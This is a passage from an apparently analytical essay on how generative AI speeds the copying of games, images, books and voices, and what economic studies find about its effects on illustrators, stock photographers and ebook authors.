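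Other developers had the same experience later that year. On 24 August, *There's A Game About Finding A Needle In A 5-Million-Piece Haystack* (Shepard, 2026) reported on a prototype that had no name and no page on Steam, the main shop for computer games. By 17 September, clones were spreading there (Zollner, 2026, *Viral Needle In A Haystack Simulator Spawns Countless Clones*). *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* (zukalous, 2026) reports that one imitator released a complete game before the original developer could. The developer added the word "original" to the game's listing, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Steam ripoff market is so bad*.

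AI doesn't explain all of this copying. The makers of one haystack clone complained that another was "byte-for-byte identical" to theirs (Parker, 2026, *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned*). If that is true, the second clone's makers copied the files, which doesn't require a generative model.

Clips of Jonah Warren's *Sloppy Forgeries*, a game in which players race to copy famous paintings, took off on Instagram around May 2026, and a similar game appeared on the children's gaming platform Roblox on 25 June. *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries* (Klepek, 2026) reports that people have played the copy more than 4.5 million times. The copy's developer credited Warren's game, but Roblox offers no way to link to it. It is not publicly known whether the developer used AI to make the copy or how much it has earned.

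Warren brought his release forward by a few months. His direct losses may be small, because Roblox and Steam have largely separate audiences, as the games analyst Simon Carless told Klepek. Some developers have welcomed copies. *Indie devs behind viral fishing game say "AI slop" clones helped promote* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the game's makers said AI clones had promoted their game.

If copies go on sale before the original, lead time falls below zero and the damage from faster copying no longer has a fixed limit. In the earlier example, an originator who keeps half the monthly earnings nets $4,000 if the copies arrive on the first day of sales. If demand is already running and the copies come out three months before the original, the originator nets $1,000, and if they come out four months before, nothing. Fry's sold-out dress has the same problem, because demand continues while the original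 is out of stock.

Creators can avoid being copied by showing less of their work. Holmér told the news site 404 Media that she now hesitates to post hers. In *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求*, 松本 (2026) reports that someone threatened to release an AI clone of a developer's game first unless the developer paid a "ransom". The same article describes a Japanese developer who stopped posting twice-weekly progress updates. But small studios find customers by showing clips and demos. zukalous, who runs a site on game marketing, thinks releasing a game without warning is worse than being cloned.

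zukalous also argues that few games are at risk. In his view, a copy threatens the original only if the idea has already gone extremely viral, the artwork is not distinctive, and other games have explored the genre. This is a marketer's judgement, not a measurement. It does fit the cases above, most of which involve a simple idea that a short clip conveys completely.

Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported in August that current AI models mostly remake existing games, and that getting something that looks original takes many expensive rounds of prompting. The models therefore save more time on copying a game than on inventing one.

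Several of the people in these stories worked alone, but established companies copy too. According to Zwiezen's account of 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, a former employee of the Moldovan publisher Midnight Works said the company had long recreated popular games in a few months, given them similar names and sold them for a few dollars. It had recently used generative AI at every step, from 3D models to the banners and screenshots in the shop listing. This comes from one unnamed person, who describes a company that had no trouble copying games before AI and now does it faster.

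### Pictures

The tools for copying a style are fastest for images, but the evidence about sales is weakest there. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and Greg Rutkowski, the artist its early users named most often in prompts, complained that searches for his name were turning up pictures he hadn't made. In November, Stability AI released a second version that responded much less to his name. The company attributed the change to the software that interprets prompts, though many people thought it had removed his work from the training data. By summer 2023, users had shared an add-on that restored his style.

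Dropping Rutkowski from a general model therefore delayed imitation by less than a year. This history shows when people could imitate him, but not when anyone first sold an imitation or whether he lost commissions. The model trained on Kim Jung Gi's drawings doesn't show how quickly imitations go on sale either, since its developer was not selling copies. Tomer Hanuka did find imitations on sale, but his style was already well known, so there is no obvious date from which to measure the delay.

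Prompt counts also combine hobbyists' prompts with sellers'. No Film School's *Which Directors Are People Using AI to Rip-Off The Most?* describes a count of names in almost 5 million prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Wes Anderson was the most popular film director, with 92,378 prompts, and Alphonse Mucha, who died in 1939, led all artists with 230,794. Many of the resulting pictures were probably jokes that nobody tried to sell.

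OpenAI released a new image feature on 25 March 2025, and its pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli quickly went viral (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*). Brands joined in within days, according to The Interline, a fashion technology magazine. They used the style commercially, to promote themselves, but were not selling Ghibli-style films or prints. The clearest gain went to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour.

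Ghibli had been making films for about forty years, so it had already earned whatever it could from a head start over imitators. The studio had not officially responded by April 2025, and any effect on its income is unknown. A new illustrator whose style became a craze that quickly would be in a much worse position, with no back catalogue or famous name.

An earlier launch shows how quickly AI pictures can spread on a site where artists compete for attention. NovelAI, a subscription service costing as little as $10 a month, released an anime-style picture generator on 3 October 2022. In November, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing such art, were AI-made, compared with 4 percent of comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues' figures rely mainly on uploaders to label AI work, though Pixiv also checks. The AI pictures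 imitate a whole genre, and many of the people posting them were not selling anything.

### Books and voices

There are fewer cases with known dates in which a new success in books or music led to a copy. In August 2023 the American publishing expert Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were AI-generated. Amazon removed them after she publicised the problem. The sellers were using a reputation she had built over many years, so she lost control of her name more than any lead time.

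In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Streaming services removed it about two weeks later. Both singers had been stars for years, and a voice can take only minutes to imitate once recordings exist. For famous performers, how quickly platforms remove copies therefore matters more than how quickly imitators make them.

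### What it would take to measure the lag

No published study appears to measure the time between success and copying across many works. The evidence consists of cases that reporters chose because they were striking, so it leaves out successes that nobody copied.

| Original | When it caught on | Copy | Approximate gap | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threes* | February 2014 | Clone in another market | 6 days | No |
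| *Unpacking* | November 2021 | Free phone game | 2–3 months | No |
| Rotating *Tetris* | March 2026 | Clones, later in app stores | Days for the first | Yes |
| *Sloppy Forgeries* | May 2026 | Roblox game | Over a month | Unknown |
| Haystack game | August 2026 | Complete game on Steam | About two months or less | Disputed |

These gaps don't shrink steadily over time. The shortest measured one comes from 2014, and the games differ too much in complexity to compare directly. The clearer change is that copyists in 2026 were working from games that were not yet on sale.

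*Copycats vs. Original Mobile Apps*, by Quan Wang, Beibei Li and Param Vir Singh, comes closest to a systematic study. It covers 10,100 iPhone action games. Their software compared the games' descriptions and reviews, grouped similar games, and labelled the earliest release in each group as the original. INFORMS's *Imitation is the most sincere form of flattery* (2018) reports that the share of originals among new games fell from 90 percent in 2012 to 45 percent in 2017, while monthly releases grew from 50 to more than 400. That works out at roughly 45 originals and 5 copies a month at the start, and at least 180 originals and 220 copies at the end. Both numbers rose before generative AI, copies much faster than originals.

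Part of the fall in the share may come from the method. As a catalogue grows, a new game is more likely to resemble an older one by chance, and the software would then count it as a copy. The study also found no clear average effect of copies on downloads, but it didn't measure how soon the copies came. *Fashion informatics and the network of fashion knockoffs* uses web data to map which brands copy which, but it doesn't appear to measure how quickly they do so either.

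A dataset built on the grouping method could measure the lag. For each work, it would need the date when the public first saw it, the date when it became a success by a fixed rule, such as entering a top-100 chart, and the date when the first lookalike went on sale. The date when the public first saw the work is essential because a rule that treats the earliest release as the original, as described in the study's *Online Appendix A*, would label one of the haystack clones as the original and the real one as a copy. *Remote Work* (2026) has the same weakness because it counts an app feature as original if no other app in the category has released it before.

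The dataset must also include successes that nobody copied. Suppose 100 games become hits, of which 40 are copied within a month, 20 are copied later and 40 are never copied. Among the copied games, the median time to the first copy is under a month, but 60 percent of all the hits go through their first month without being copied.

Some lookalikes are coincidences. Two other games about forging paintings came out in 2023, before *Sloppy Forgeries* went viral, though Warren had been showing his game since 2018. Researchers could estimate how often such coincidences happen by counting the lookalikes that follow similar works that did not succeed. They could then use difference-in-differences to compare how much the lag between a work's success and its copies shortened after 2022 for games and ebooks, where a model can make most of the product, with how much it shortened for clothes.

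Finally, the dataset would need to record who sold each copy and whether they used AI. Sellers' accounts would help separate businesses from hobbyists. AI use is harder to establish because Roblox, unlike Steam, does not ask developers to disclose it.

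## What happened to image makers when AI images arrived

Economists know more about how AI pictures affected artists' sales and output than about how quickly copies appear. Several image platforms admitted AI pictures, or faced a powerful new generator, on a known date in 2022 or 2023, so researchers could estimate the effect using difference-in-differences. The results come from the period of early generators, which struggled to keep a character consistent across pictures. Most of these studies look for crowding out, in which human creators produce less or leave because AI works compete with theirs.

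### A stock-image platform that admitted AI

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a platform that licenses pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, every image costs the same, and the artist receives a third of the price. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It still refused AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns.

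Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market. AI images stayed off sale in the 395 markets for brands such as Starbucks, which served as the comparison group, but sellers could offer them in markets such as "tennis ball". The study's summary reports 88 percent more active sellers, 78 percent more new images and 39 percent more sales. The figures for images and sales are too low, because they are raw coefficients on the natural logarithm of each outcome. A coefficient b means

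percentage change = 100 × (e^b − 1)

When b is small, it is close to the percentage, but the two diverge for large effects. The table converts the estimates for the period after the policy took effect to percentages.

| Monthly outcome per market | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | 0.636 | +89% |
| New images | 0.786 | +119% |
| Images sold | 0.390 | +48% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −0.247 | −22% |
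| New non-AI images | −0.217 | −20% |
| Non-AI images sold | −0.379 | −32% |

The percentages are approximate, because Goldberg and Lam added one to every count so that they could include months with no sales.

The market grew while sales of human-made images fell by about a third. Fewer sellers shared those sales, so average sales per remaining seller fell by only about 12 percent. But the sellers who left seem to have had pictures that were harder to sell, so a typical seller who stayed probably lost more than 12 percent. Some of the sellers who appear to have left may instead have switched to AI images.

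Since prices on the platform can't fall, tougher competition leaves more images unsold. In the markets that later admitted AI, about 24 percent of new images sold before the change. Goldberg and Lam estimate that AI lowered a human-made image's chance of selling by 5.6 percentage points. For example, a photographer might spend $200 on a shoot that yields 100 images and earn $10 per sale. If 24 images sell, the photographer makes $40. If an average of 18.4 sell, the photographer loses $16 on average.

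The evidence that human sellers lost sales is stronger than the evidence that the market grew. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale happened in the month the image was uploaded. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the estimated growth in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 percent, but the fall in sales of human-made images stayed at about a third.

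Photographers can also sell in both kinds of market. If some moved from tennis balls to Starbucks cups when AI arrived, uploads of brand pictures would rise, and the comparison would overstate the harm in other markets. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand markets whose pictures least resembled those in other markets, and got broadly similar results.

Their estimates only partly support their claim that production in niche markets tipped almost completely to AI. Total uploads rose by 163 percent in the smaller half of markets and by 85 percent in the larger half, so AI images did enter small markets faster. But uploads of human-made images fell by only 13 percent in small markets, compared with 25 percent in large ones, and their sales fell by 23 percent, compared with 38 percent. Across all the markets that admitted AI, human-made images still made up 64 percent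 of new uploads.

The claim in the study's summary that variety rose by 28 to 35 percent needs a similar correction. In the main results, the differences among each month's new images grew by about 6 percent, and those among the human-made images shrank by about 4 percent.

Legal rules may have kept some human sellers in the market without protecting their income. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's signed release, which a seller of AI images may find hard to supply. Fewer human sellers left the markets that mostly showed people, and Goldberg and Lam think the releases helped human sellers stand out. But sales of human-made images fell by about 30 percent both in those markets and in the others.

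### Lost attention on Pixiv

Most pictures on Pixiv are free to view. Illustrators earn money by turning some viewers into paying subscribers, taking commissions or selling books. Kim and colleagues studied illustrators who were already on the site when the NovelAI generator launched in October 2022. They compared them with comic artists, because AI pictures had barely reached comics. Fewer than one in 200 of the illustrators switched mainly to AI.

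In the six months after the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer works than expected from the comparison with comic artists. The average illustrator had been posting about 1.6 works a month, so the drop was roughly one work over six months. The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators cut back by about 15 percent. The less productive half posted about 7 percent more, perhaps because AI helped some of them with early sketches.

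Kim and colleagues also report that uploads fell by 14.3 percent among commercial illustrators, whose posts mostly link to sites that sell their work, and by 9.4 percent among other illustrators. This gap may not mean that people who depend on the income withdrew most. The 14.3 percent comes from a comparison with commercial comic artists, who increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists. Compared with non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4 percent. The larger figure may owe as much to the increase among commercial comic artists as to a decline among illustrators.

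Attention fell much more. Viewers bookmark pictures they want to keep, and Pixiv records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, human-made illustrations gained about 30 percent fewer bookmarks a month than expected from the comparison with comics. Comics and illustrations had already begun to diverge shortly before the launch, possibly because of an unusually large comics fair in August 2022, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Bookmarks earn illustrators no money directly, but an illustrator with fewer admirers has fewer potential subscribers.

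Kim and colleagues then checked whether illustrators lost more where they faced more AI pictures. Most work on Pixiv is fan art for franchises such as Pokémon, and AI users favoured some franchises over others. The measure of crowding for each franchise is

crowding = monthly AI illustrations after the launch ÷ monthly illustrations before it

In a franchise with a crowding score of 0.5, illustrators' uploads fell by about 6 percent more than in one with a score of 0.1, and bookmarks per picture fell by about 38 percent more. Chance could explain the difference in uploads, but the evidence for the difference in bookmarks is strong. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists working on the same franchise, so a franchise going out of fashion would produce this pattern only if it lost illustration fans faster than comic fans.

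Some illustrators responded by moving away from crowded subjects. Artists tag their pictures with descriptions such as "black hair" to help viewers find them. The 15 percent of illustrators whose usual tags attracted the most AI pictures reduced the share of the most crowded tags among those they used from about 20 percent to about 18 percent. The 15 percent most exposed to AI pictures through their franchises began to draw for slightly more franchises each month. Kim and colleagues see this as a way to spread risk, since AI is less likely to crowd several franchises at once.

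These changes are small, and they may not all be responses to AI. Artists chosen because they used certain tags unusually heavily will tend to move back towards the average anyway. Changing a tag is also much easier than changing a style, so an illustrator may have relabelled the same kind of picture. The data end in March 2023, shortly before Pixiv restricted mass uploads of AI work, and don't include incomes.

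### Cheaper commissions in China

Three days after the NovelAI generator launched, hackers leaked the model, and anyone could run it almost for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers post commissions with a price range and artists offer to take them. Before the leak, few people in China could use a foreign generator. The study compares orders from January 2022 to February 2023 for full-length anime characters, which the model drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which the researchers thought it drew badly.

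Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These numbers can't all be right, because a 64 percent fall in price with 121 percent more orders would lower revenue by about 20 percent. They are again raw coefficients, not percentages. After conversion, the average price fell by 47 percent, orders rose by 235 percent and revenue rose by 76 percent, which are consistent.

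The average price can fall even if no artist charges less. Suppose a site sells ten drawings a week at 1,000 yuan each, and new customers then order twenty more at 300 yuan. The average price falls by 47 percent and revenue rises by 60 percent, although the original customers still pay 1,000 yuan. Something like this probably happened on Mihuashi. Most of the growth came from personal orders, whose average price fell by 63 percent. Orders with a commercial licence became only about 9 percent cheaper, and their number rose by almost half.

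Among studies of image makers, this one most strongly supports the claim that cheap production enlarges the market. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the later orders, so newcomers with a generator took little of the work. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many artists shared the extra revenue or whether those artists used the leaked model themselves.

The data also don't include hours worked, so the change in artists' hourly pay is unknown. If each drawing took as long as before, artists did more than three times the work for less than twice the money, and their hourly pay fell by almost half. If the model halved the time per drawing, hourly pay stayed about the same.

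The design is also weak because it compares only one affected category with one comparison category. Any other change that raised demand for character drawings but not for wallpapers, such as a popular new game, would look like an effect of AI. The study's standard errors don't reflect this uncertainty. They are almost zero because the usual method is unreliable with so few groups. The revenue figures also use the low end of customers' posted price ranges, and only about a third of orders were completed. Completed orders show a similar pattern, though, with revenue up by about 97 percent.

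### Artists who held their work back

Artists may post less because AI pictures take their audience, or because they don't want AI companies to train on their work. In 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion came out, the stock-photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for AI research. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, found that photographers whose work was in the dataset then uploaded about 40 percent fewer new pictures. They were also more likely to leave the site, and professional and popular photographers cut back the most. AI pictures could not yet have taken their customers, so the use of their work for training seems to have been enough to drive some of them away.

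The photographers who stayed began to upload pictures with keywords more like those of existing pictures. If the pictures themselves also became more like existing ones, using pictures to train AI may have discouraged unusual work as well as reducing the total amount.

DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site, launched an image generator on 11 November 2022 and by default allowed it to train on every work there. Artists protested, and the site reversed the default two days later. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,947 artists who did not use AI and whose work the site had featured. Through the end of 2023, digital artists published 21 percent fewer works there than a comparison with craft artists, such as jewellers and woodworkers, would predict. Other estimation methods give declines of 10 to 19 percent, and the result from a simple linear model is consistent with no effect.

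Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had a professional Instagram account. Digital artists posted 24 percent less on DeviantArt, but their Instagram posting changed by only about 6 percent. Lin concludes that they were hiding their work from the generator and making as much art as before. However, the Instagram estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from an 18 percent fall to an 8 percent rise.

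Human artists may have posted less on DeviantArt because it became harder to get noticed there, not only because they feared AI training. Artists who adopted AI after the launch published 55 to 60 percent more works on the site, and new AI users joined them. Lin found no sign that artists kept their best work off DeviantArt. On Instagram, works that artists posted to both sites had always received more likes than works they posted only to Instagram, and the gap did not change. The true fall may be larger, because the data leave out artists who deleted their DeviantArt accounts before Lin collected it.

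Platforms can also influence artists through the stance they take on AI art. Huang, Fu and Ghose, in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art sites. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator in 2023, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. According to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, the creators worried mainly about being replaced, low-quality pictures and copyright.

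According to a Marketing Science Institute summary, the fall on Lofter was more than 15 percent and lasted at least six months, although Lofter withdrew the generator within a month. Competition from the generator can hardly explain a fall that lasted so much longer than the tool did. The size of the fall is less certain, since Lin cites an earlier version of the research that estimated it at 40 to 50 percent.

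Sellers on the stock-image platform also reacted early. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the new policy, when few AI images were on sale, uploads of human-made images fell by 14 percent and the number of active human sellers fell by 16 percent. Part of the crowding out that Goldberg and Lam measured therefore happened before human sellers faced much competition from AI images.

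Artists who hide their work become harder to copy but also harder to find, like the game developers who stopped showing clips. Hiding does little harm to an illustrator whose clients already know where to find new work, but it hurts a beginner much more.

### Pay and jobs beyond the platforms

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses government data from 2017 to 2024 to study American artists as a whole, comparing artistic occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. It finds little evidence that exposure lowered earnings through 2023. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023 according to some of the estimates, but not all.

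This is weak evidence about illustrators, because the exposure score estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with, not what image generators can do. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives scores of 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators and special-effects artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. Even if composers did as well as dancers, illustrators could have lost half their commissions.

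Hourly pay can also fall while earnings hold steady. In the household survey that Makridis uses, which includes the self-employed, artists in exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024. Their hours rose starting in 2022 and stayed higher. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so something else may explain part of the increase in hours.

In an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis said that the estimates had large standard errors and covered only the early days of the technology. Writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he suggests that trouble would probably appear in hiring and contracts before pay.

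*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) finds that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform lost both work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, and that the release of image generators had similar effects. Freelancers have to win each job separately, so they can lose income as soon as a client tries a generator, whereas an employee loses income only if the employer cuts their salary or dismisses them.

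*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, including illustrators and designers, between October 2025 and January 2026. Most were verified as professionals through a portfolio or other proof. Of those who answered, 80 percent thought they were competing with AI, 54 percent said it had reduced their income, and 75 percent said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. A third said that clients or employers now expected work faster.

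These figures probably exaggerate the harm to artists in general. Jiang and colleagues found many participants through artists they knew and through social media, and told them the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong complaints. Of those surveyed, 92 percent strongly disliked generative AI, yet 43 percent still reported no change in income. The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of AI from those of a general shortage of work.

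Some of the artists had found clients who wanted human work. One illustrator chose customers who valued art made without AI, and another said that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more buyers. Others described new burdens, such as recording themselves at work to prove that a picture was their own.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because different things can change in each market. The stock-image platform fixes its prices, so added competition leaves more images unsold. Customers on Mihuashi set their own budgets, so people who could never have afforded a drawing can place a small order. Viewers on Pixiv and DeviantArt mostly pay nothing, so the effects appear in bookmarks and uploads. A 10 percent fall in uploads could accompany a much larger loss of income or no loss.

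Average earnings can mislead even more, because people who leave the trade drop out of the average. Suppose four illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $60,000 a year, an average of $30,000. AI then lowers everyone's income by 10 percent, and the lowest earner leaves. The remaining three earn $18,000, $27,000 and $54,000, so the average rises to $33,000 even though each of them earns less. Makridis found slower job growth in 2023, which makes this a real possibility, but the evidence is too mixed to show that it happened.

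Platform data can exaggerate losses. An artist who stops posting on DeviantArt may keep selling elsewhere, and a photographer who leaves one stock site may join another. To learn how their incomes changed, researchers would have to follow them across platforms.

The studies also sample different artists. Lin studies artists whom DeviantArt featured, whereas Kim and colleagues include everyone who posted on Pixiv, where the typical illustrator uploads about once a month. Kim and colleagues think this explains why their estimated fall is smaller than Lin's, since their most prolific illustrators cut back by more than the average. But the studies also measure responses to different events, because DeviantArt's artists were reacting to the use of their work for training as well as to new competition.

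### What the losses reveal about originality

The stock-image and Pixiv studies are strong evidence that AI pictures substitute for human ones, at least where buyers or viewers want a certain kind of picture and don't mind who made it. The Mihuashi study shows that cheap drawings can also bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Both effects occurred on the stock-image platform.

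None of these studies identifies who invented a style and who followed it. Goldberg and Lam's finding that quality rose does not settle this, because they measure quality with software that learned which images had sold before AI arrived. The software gives high scores to pictures that resemble those that sold before, so it may underrate a picture unlike anything on the platform. In Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), Goldberg says of the human sellers' departures, "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." By this measure, the "bad ones" could include artists whose work was merely unusual.

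On Pixiv, "original" means only that a picture doesn't use an existing franchise, so an illustrator can invent a character, draw it in the most common anime style, and still call the work original. Established creators who mostly posted original work in this sense had about twice the odds of switching to AI, other things being equal. The label is therefore a poor guide to who was making something new.

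The return to originality depends on what happens to imitators as well as to originators. In the earlier example with a year's lead time, a fall of about a third in both their earnings was enough to erase the originator's $9,800 advantage, and Goldberg and Lam found a fall of about that size in sales of human-made images. But AI might reduce the imitator's earnings more, because a generator can replace routine work more easily. If the originator's earnings fell by 32 percent and the imitator's by 60 percent, the originator would still net $2,600 more.

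## What happened in books and music

Most studies of AI pictures counted uploads or sales on one website, so they couldn't follow what artists earned. Books are easier to study because Amazon has more than two thirds of the world's ebook market and software can scan a book for signs of AI writing. Two 2026 studies of Amazon ebooks seem to disagree, in large part because one measures how many books authors publish and the other measures how much each book earns. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors active before language models have kept publishing, and that readers have gained modestly. In a study of how AI floods the book market, Chakrabarty and colleagues find that novels with no AI text now earn less than they did in 2023.

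### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel counted the new English-language ebooks in Amazon's 30 categories from 2020 to 2025, about ten million in all. Monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, but growth varied by category. The busiest month of 2025 brought 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, 5.3 times as many self-help books and 3.1 times as many romances. General literature and fiction grew by only about a third.

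The researchers estimated how many of these books contained AI text by running 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, the detector used in the imitation experiments. The share with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022. It rose to 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed half in 2025.

Researchers checked the detected share of AI books by assuming that AI accounts for every release above the 2022 level. If releases triple, for example, AI books would make up two thirds of the total. The shares calculated this way were close to the detected ones, which suggests that the detector works and that people are still writing about as many books without AI as in 2022.

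Readers use the AI books much less than other books. Reimers and Waldfogel measure use by the number of ratings, which closely follows sales, and adjust for how long a book has been available. AI books collect about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month.

Most of the gap in ratings between AI books and other books comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, more than 40 percent of the 2023–2025 books by new authors contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used AI more. In 2023, AI books in these categories collected about 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, but only about 35 percent fewer than other books by the same author. By 2025, the overall gap had narrowed to about 78 percent. Authors' experience with AI didn't clearly explain the narrowing,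 so better models probably did.

So far, releasing many more books has not improved the best ones, although Waldfogel's earlier theory of unpredictable hits said this was possible. The 200 most-used new books in each category and month get no more use in categories where releases grew faster. Books ranked below the top 200 do get more use in those categories, so readers have more moderately popular books to choose from.

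The May 2026 version of the study compares each year's new books with the subset that has no AI text. It estimates that AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 estimate falls to 3.2 percent if readers see books as very close substitutes and rises to 9.8 percent if they don't. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) describes an earlier version that used a different comparison and put the gain at roughly 10 percent for the peak rate of release. The newest revision, which replaced "Quality" with "Usage" in the title, describes the gain as only modest.

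Worked backwards, the same formula implies that human-written books would lose some usage. If new books make up a small part of the market that the formula assumes, a 7.2 percent gain for buyers in 2025 means that AI books drew about 12 percent of the usage of that year's releases. A little over half of that would be additional reading. The rest would come from human-written books, which would lose about 5 percent of their usage. This loss follows from the formula's assumptions about how readers choose and has not been measured.

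Reimers and Waldfogel tested for crowding out by counting the books that established authors released. They collected all 479,650 titles published in the eight smaller categories between 2008 and 2025. They grouped authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 by the date of their first book, and adjusted for how output changes over a career. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and has risen since 2024. In the newest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel report that these authors released books without AI text at a steady rate, so the increase came from books that contain it.

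That is good evidence that established authors haven't stopped writing, unlike some illustrators in the Pixiv study, who posted less. But an author whose books each earn 20 percent less has to publish 25 percent more books to earn the same.

### What each novel earned

Chakrabarty and colleagues had daily sales data, so they could measure revenue directly. They studied self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded books with almost no sales activity, drew a random sample from the rest, and ended up with 14,419 titles with sales data until late June 2026. They obtained the full text of each book and ran every chapter through Pangram.

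The table compares titles by the share of their text that Pangram flagged. Sales and revenue cover each book's launch window, which runs from any advance orders to 90 days after release.

| Text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

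On average, a book with substantial AI text (more than 25 percent) earned about half as much as a book with none. The pattern holds with a stricter cutoff of 50 percent, under which AI books made up 15 percent of titles and 7.1 percent of revenue.

These books' share of all copies sold each quarter, as opposed to copies sold at launch, rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. They are less common among the biggest sellers, making up 10 percent of the top 5 percent. But one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million. Both amounts are what customers paid, before Amazon took its share.

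Most people who publish an AI book don't become prolific. Of 824 author names that released a book with substantial AI text, 385 released another within the following year, and 287 of those published more books per month than before. The most productive reached dozens of books a year. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes one man who has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy, and who tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

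Revenue per book in the launch window fell in six of the eight genres from 2023 releases to 2025 releases. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose by 35 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that AI spread latest and least in that genre.

### Growth that the sample builds in

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. The design of the sample would produce much of this pattern even without AI, which makes it weaker evidence of market dilution than it appears.

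The sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter, nothing in it is more than three months old, but by the first quarter of 2026 it holds thirteen quarters' worth of releases. This alone can lower average revenue per title. If 100 books came out every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much every quarter after that, always selling at least a few copies, then by the thirteenth quarter 13 times as many titles would be selling. Revenue would only have doubled, because older books earn so little. Revenue per selling title would have fallen from $1,000 to about $154, even though each new book earned as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

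The same problem exaggerates the growth of the catalogue. Krass reports that it grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew 7-fold, but the catalogue figure counts every book released since January 2023, while the sales figure covers a single quarter. Even at a constant rate of releases, the catalogue would have reached 13 times its size after the first quarter by early 2026. The 38-fold growth therefore means that the average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first.

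The launch-window comparison gives every book the same length of time to sell, so a 2025 novel doesn't look worse merely because it is newer, or a 2023 novel because its best months are over. Looking only at books with no AI text also rules out one explanation, that the average fell because many poor sellers containing AI text joined the market.

The fall could still have other causes. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for every group of books, even though AI text was already spreading fast, so something else affects revenue from year to year. A few very successful fantasy novels, or a fashion for the genre, could explain why fantasy did better. With only eight genres, it is hard to separate such changes in taste from the effect of AI.

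Weaker human authors may also have joined the market, which would lower the average for books without AI text even if no established author earned less. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written releases held steady, which makes a large influx less likely, though they counted all categories, not just genre fiction. If struggling authors were the most likely to switch to AI, as the same data suggest, their switching should have raised the average for books without AI text. The fall that Chakrabarty and colleagues found would then understate what a typical human author lost.

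Another possibility is that some books classified as having no AI text contain it. In the imitation experiment, Pangram flagged only 3 percent of passages from models fine-tuned on one author. Probably few self-publishers fine-tune models this way, and the detector has improved since, but a growing number of undetected AI books would lower the group's average.

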